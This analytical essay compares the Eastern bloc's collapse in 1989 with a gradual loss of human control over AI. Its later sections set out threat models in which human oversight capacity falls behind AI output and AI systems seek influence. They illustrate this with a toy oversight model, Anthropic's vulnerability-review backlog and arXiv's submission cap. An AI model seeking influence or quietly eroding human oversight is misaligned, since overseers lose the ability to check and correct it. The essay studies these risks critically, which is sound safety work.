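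A review in the Dublin Review of Books objects that the collapse was political rather than financial, since North Korea went bankrupt and its regime survived. The review also questions the book's choice of case studies, which are East Germany, Poland and Romania, with much less on Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The limited coverage of Czechoslovakia is a problem for the argument about debt, because the establishment there gave up within days without having had to borrow heavily.

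North Korea's survival is good evidence that bankruptcy alone was not enough to bring down a communist regime. Kotkin also seems to think it was not enough, and he writes that East Germany "collapsed because the Soviet Union let it". In his account, debt lowered officials' morale and made them less willing to defend the system, which would have made collapse more likely. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of what most officials thought about foreign debt, and East Germany's leaders kept the figures secret even from much of the party.

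At a Stanford presentation of the book, someone asked whether the real cause was the governments' lack of legitimacy. According to Baltic Worlds, the reply was that legitimacy had been lacking for years, whereas the economy deteriorated rapidly in the 1980s. A constant condition cannot explain a change, but this argument also counts against debt, since Poland was already insolvent in 1981. Soviet policy changed after both of these conditions were in place.

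Kotkin's comparison with China has a similar weakness. A million people gathered in Tiananmen Square, the Chinese leadership sent in the army, and the party is still in power. He takes this as evidence of what an establishment can do if it keeps its nerve. But China's economy was also growing fast and did not depend on Western banks to stay solvent, so the comparison cannot show how much of the party's survival was due to its leaders' nerve and how much to its economic position.

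### Could Moscow have acted differently?

The end of Soviet protection affected the whole bloc, so whether the collapse was avoidable depends largely on whether the Soviet Union could have avoided the policies it chose. Grieveson and colleagues summarise three answers. One is Yegor Gaidar's, who argued that policy could do little by the time Gorbachev took over and that only higher oil prices or cheaper loans could have saved the Soviet Union. Gorbachev made mistakes, but in Gaidar's view they did not change the nature of the crisis.

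If higher oil prices could have prevented the collapse, it was not strictly inevitable, since it depended on the oil market. But Gaidar's position is stronger than this suggests, because prices would have had to stay high. The average price of oil did not return to its 1985 level until 2000.

Vladimir Kontorovich blamed the reforms themselves, and the historian Vladislav Zubok's 2021 book on the Soviet collapse supplies much of the detail for such an argument. Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol cost the state a great deal of tax revenue. He then sent 70,000 inspectors to check the quality of Soviet goods, and they rejected so many that whole supply chains broke down. A law that took effect in 1988 let state enterprises keep their profits, which they used to raise wages instead of buying machinery. New cooperatives bought goods at fixed state prices and resold them at market prices. Gorbachev's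 advisers wanted to reform the fixed prices, but he feared that raising them would discredit his political reforms.

Zubok and Kontorovich argue persuasively that different policies could have kept the Soviet economy going for longer, but those policies would not necessarily have kept Eastern Europe communist. Gorbachev seems to have decided to leave the allies to themselves around the beginning of 1987, before most of the economic damage was done, so a Soviet Union with a healthier budget might still have let them go.

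Zubok connects the allies' debts with Soviet policy. In 1986 Jaruzelski told the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, that debts to Western banks had "handcuffed" Poland's economy and that Moscow could let the country "live or perish". Soviet leaders dismissed proposals for closer economic ties, including a common currency for the bloc. After visiting Prague in 1987, Gorbachev said he had told the Czechoslovaks not to "count on living at our expense". The indebted allies were seeking help while the Soviet Union was trying to stop providing it.

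Grieveson and colleagues conclude that policymakers, the planned economy and the world economy all contributed to the collapse. They borrow the economist Joseph Berliner's image of the three as a jockey, a horse and a racetrack. Rising oil prices and interest rates hurt, and the planned economy sold too little in the West to cope with them. But they think the outcome could have been different without a series of policy mistakes, including the borrowing of the 1970s, the Soviet Union's waste of its oil income, and Gorbachev's reforms. They give little weight to Western recessions and find the popular idea that American military spending brought down the Soviet Union "quite thin".

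This conclusion is sensible, but it does not show how much each of the three factors mattered, and by its own account the study has not explained why the collapse came when it did. The study also covers how the economies might have survived in more depth than how the governments might have, although in Hungary and Czechoslovakia the governments fell before the economies did.

### Hidden opposition and hindsight

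Almost nobody predicted the collapse of 1989, but the economist Timur Kuran explained how it could have been likely anyway. People who live under a dictatorship hide what they think, and each will protest only when enough others are already doing so. In a group of ten, for example, one person might be willing to protest alone, two might join once there are two protesters, and the other seven might need three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first person protests and nobody follows. But if a price rise or a bad winter makes one of the two willing to join after the first, there are now two protesters, so the next person joins, and so on until all ten are protesting.

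Neither outsiders nor the group's own members could have seen how close it was to a revolt. Economic trouble that made people only slightly angrier might therefore have had no visible effect for years and then a huge one. This fits the speed of events in Leipzig and Prague, but it is difficult to test because people keep their thresholds for joining a revolt to themselves.

The fact that the bloc collapsed does not show that collapse was likely. The historian Timothy Garton Ash, quoted in the Dublin Review of Books, warns of "hindsight bias", the habit of treating what happened as more probable than alternatives that seemed real at the time. One alternative he cites is a crackdown like the one in Tiananmen Square. On 9 October Erich Mielke's special troops were waiting in Leipzig. If they had been ordered to attack and had obeyed, the East German government might have lasted longer, even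 with the same debts and factories.

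## Declining capacity to oversee AI as a precondition of losing control

The Eastern bloc's governments grew weaker for a decade or more and then lost power within months. Some AI safety researchers think people could lose control of AI in a similar way. They describe people handing more and more work to AI systems, becoming less able to check it, and finding out too late that they cannot take back control. These researchers did not base their arguments on Eastern Europe, so the comparison needs testing.

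### The idea of a gradual loss of control

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early statement of this worry in his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He expected AI to be better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are not. A police force, for example, can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and a system trained by trial and error to lower the figure will do whichever works. In his scenario, people at first notice such failures and choose better measures, but eventually this work becomes too complex for them, so they automate it as well.

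Christiano also feared that some AI systems would come to seek influence, and that people would need automated defences against systems that could outthink them. Society might then depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. He thought a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack would probably trigger such a failure, with dependence on AI as the precondition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

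In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people might be unable to reverse course once they had delegated enough work to AI systems. By then, almost everyone doing the world's work would oppose going back, and most of these "people" would be AI systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, that reason disappears. Competition speeds up the change, because a company that supervises its AI closely may lose business to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and warn that human review of AI decisions may itself depend on more AI.

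Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict or organised resistance. The events of 1989 support him, since opposition grew much faster than almost anyone had predicted. But when Poland's opposition took over the government, it also inherited the country's debt. Protest could likewise change who controls AI without making anyone better at overseeing it.

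Other recent work defines loss of control narrowly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires a permanent loss of influence with no realistic way to restore it, which excludes dependence on AI and temporary delegation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. By either standard, weak oversight is at most a precondition of losing control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go undetected until people have given up their authority.

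### A model of overseer capacity

Overseer capacity is the skill, time, information and authority people have to check and correct what AI systems do. Whether it is enough depends on how much work needs checking. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that people are more likely to understand an AI system when there are fewer systems and more human labour goes into each deployment.

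Suppose people can check everything at the start. After n months:

share they can check = ((1 + monthly growth of capacity) ÷ (1 + monthly growth of work))ⁿ

If AI work grows by 10 percent a month and the capacity to oversee it by 2 percent, the share that can be overseen falls from 100 percent to (1.02 ÷ 1.10)¹², or about 40 percent, after a year. The growth rates are invented for the example.

| Month | Items needing review | Items people can check | Share |
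|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 6 | 177 | 113 | 64% |
| 12 | 314 | 127 | 40% |
| 24 | 985 | 161 | 16% |

People can check more items every month, so an organisation that looks only at its own output of reviews will see steady improvement.

When an organisation's staff can't check all the work it produces, it can release less, release some of it unchecked, or use AI systems as reviewers. AI reviewers are tempting for the same reason that new loans were tempting to Eastern bloc governments. Loans let a country keep importing more than it earned, and AI reviewers let an organisation keep releasing more work than its people can check.

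The weakness would show if people suddenly found that they could not trust the AI reviewers. If this happened after one year, they would have to stop 60 percent of the work or multiply their own capacity by two and a half. After two years, they would have to stop 84 percent. The bloc's debtors faced this kind of adjustment in 1981 and 1982, when banks stopped renewing their loans. Even if the yearly risk of such a shock stays constant, the cumulative risk grows, and the adjustment gets harder the later it comes.

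People's capacity to oversee AI could also shrink. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in skills that AI seems likely to take over. If capacity fell by 2 percent a month instead of rising, people could check only 25 percent of the work after a year. They may also become less willing to check. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI adviser gains influence at the rate its user stops second-guessing it, so later use will change what a safety test measured before launch. However, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, stresses that deference is not inherently a problem.

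The next table separates what these writers argue from what the comparison with debt adds.

| Eastern bloc | AI oversight | Basis for the AI step |
|---|---|---|
| Payments due grew faster than exports | Work needing review grows faster than overseer capacity | Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to outgrow oversight, but the growth rates are invented |
| New loans covered the gap | AI reviewers cover the gap | Christiano and Kulveit and colleagues expect automated checking, but the likeness to loans is an inference |
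| Governments kept paying, so the weakness stayed hidden | Work keeps passing review, so the weakness stays hidden | Mostly inference, though Christiano expects no clear moment when people agree that things have gone wrong |
| Banks stopped lending | Many AI systems fail together, or people stop trusting AI reviewers | Christiano predicts the joint failure, but the loss of trust is an inference |

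The model's weakest assumption is that people must look at everything. Factories and tax offices check samples. If people examine 300 items chosen at random and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all items contain an error they would recognise. This holds whether there are 10,000 items or 10 million, so sampling could keep ordinary work under control with very little overseer capacity. It is much less useful when a single rare error could do enormous harm, or when the people checking would not recognise an error.

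### The backlog of software flaws

Software security offers some of the best figures on how well human review keeps up with AI. The AI company Anthropic uses its Claude models to search for security flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. Outside security firms check some of the results before Anthropic reports them to the people who maintain the software. The table compares the counts Anthropic (2026) published in November with those from May, which are preserved in a copy of Anthropic's earlier page and a mailing-list post hosted by Openwall (2026).

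| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8%) | 6,376 (17%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12% of those reported) |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Between May and November, its AI models found about 15,000 more possible flaws, and the outside firms reviewed about 4,500. Human review was already far behind in May, and the number of flaws waiting for it grew from about 21,000 to almost 32,000. The growing backlog seems consistent with the model, but the share of possible flaws that people had reviewed doubled, whereas the model predicts that it should fall. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed also doubled.

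In October Anthropic began offering a way around the delay. Open-source projects can sign up to receive vulnerability reports that no human has reviewed. According to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. By November, maintainers had received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without the outside firms checking them first.

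Skipping this check leaves the work to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to decide on nine. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the count of rejections to a social media post by curl's lead developer, and adds that since late October curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because it was receiving so many reports from all sources.

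VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings and calls this a "staggering failure". Cornelißen shows that the count of 217 covers only flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Comparing fixes with all 37,966 findings is also unfair, because that total includes every crash or suspected flaw, checked or not. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain the harsh tone, but it is right that repair is much slower than discovery.

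This backlog is weak evidence about control over AI. The flaws were already in the software, so finding them did not make it less secure, although attackers with similar tools may find them before anyone fixes them. But the figures show that people are already the slow step in checking AI's output, even in a field where they can often test a claim by reproducing a crash. Review would probably be harder where no such test exists, as with advice on legislation.

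Flaws in the software that connects AI to other systems have more to do with control. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI assistants interact with other computer systems. Developers had fixed the five flaws the firm identified publicly, but many of the dozens it reported privately remained unfixed. Unfixed flaws could weaken the limits on what an assistant can reach, but Matthews does not describe any AI system escaping its limits.

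### arXiv's limit on new papers

Scientists post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that arXiv would limit each person to two submissions a month from 1 October 2026. The archive received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Annual growth therefore rose from about 10 percent to about 40 percent, and Boboris says AI tools helped to drive it.

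Growth of 40 percent a year is a little under 3 percent a month, much slower than in the model's example. If moderators' capacity grew by 2 percent a month, they would still keep up with about 90 percent of submissions after a year. Growth in the archive's artificial intelligence category is closer to the example. Submissions there grew more than sixfold in two years, or about 8 percent a month, according to Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit. At that rate, the share of submissions moderators could keep up with would fall to about half after a year.

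The archive responded by restricting submissions, which is closer to the import cuts of the early 1980s than to new borrowing. Like those cuts, the restriction has a drawback. Avasthi complains that human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record each month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools, so the archive may come to rely more on automated screening.

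Rules that require authors to do the checking also need someone to enforce them. In May arXiv said it would ban authors for a year if their papers contained clear evidence that they had not checked AI-written material. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

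The limit shows that AI can overload human review, but arXiv's moderators do not oversee AI. They screen papers from human authors, who may use AI under arXiv's rules. The episode also supports Jedlička's objection, because arXiv noticed it was falling behind and acted. It could act partly because scientists have good reasons to keep using it. A company that limited its use of AI might lose customers to competitors that did not.

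Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would be more informative about control, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. A steady rise in either would be more worrying than a queue of software reports.

### Where the comparison with debt fails

The Eastern bloc's debts had due dates, so Poland's lenders knew in March 1981 that it could not pay. Most AI oversight has no such deadline. An AI decision that nobody checked may never cause trouble, and there is no creditor to demand that someone check it. Reported software flaws come closest to having a due date, since Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy gives maintainers a limited time before Anthropic publishes the details.

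A sudden crisis is less likely in one respect when there is no creditor, because no bank can turn a manageable gap into an emergency by refusing to renew a loan. But the lack of a creditor also removes a source of warning and pressure. Hungary reformed mainly when its lenders insisted, and no lender will insist that a company hire more human reviewers. Schürer's superiors ignored his warnings about debt even though it could be expressed as a number. There is no agreed unit for the capacity to oversee AI, so a similar warning about it would be easier to dismiss.

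A bigger difference is that good AI reviewers may add real capacity, like a loan spent on a factory that earns more than it costs. Even that loan has to be repaid with interest, while a good AI reviewer keeps finding errors and has only running costs. Anthropic reports that AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes Claude's work on 25 open-source projects, a scale few human teams could have matched.

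People still need some way to tell good AI reviewers from bad ones. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the flaws they reviewed, so Claude raised few false alarms in that group. The confirmation rate doesn't measure how many flaws Claude missed, which matters more if people are relying on AI to catch dangerous errors. AI reviewers add to people's capacity for oversight as long as people can measure both false alarms and missed flaws. Without those measurements, people are trusting AI reviewers much as bankers trusted the Soviet Union to cover its allies' debts.

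Another difference is that the people of the Eastern bloc had aims of their own, and control collapsed when they stopped obeying. In the model, people can lose control of AI systems that have no aims and follow every instruction, because nobody can tell whether the results are good. Christiano's influence-seeking systems are more like a population with its own aims, but they would not need an economic slump to acquire them. Explanations of the collapse based on legitimacy and consent therefore do not carry over to AI.

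The rulers who lost control in 1989 were dictators, and many of their citizens welcomed their fall. It was a disaster for Honecker and Ceaușescu but not for most East Germans or Romanians, who soon voted in free elections. Ordinary people would not automatically benefit in the same way if humans lost control of AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument places them closer to the bloc's citizens than to its rulers. They point out that even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. Parts of Romania's army abandoned Ceaușescu, but a government with automated security forces would not have to fear such defections.
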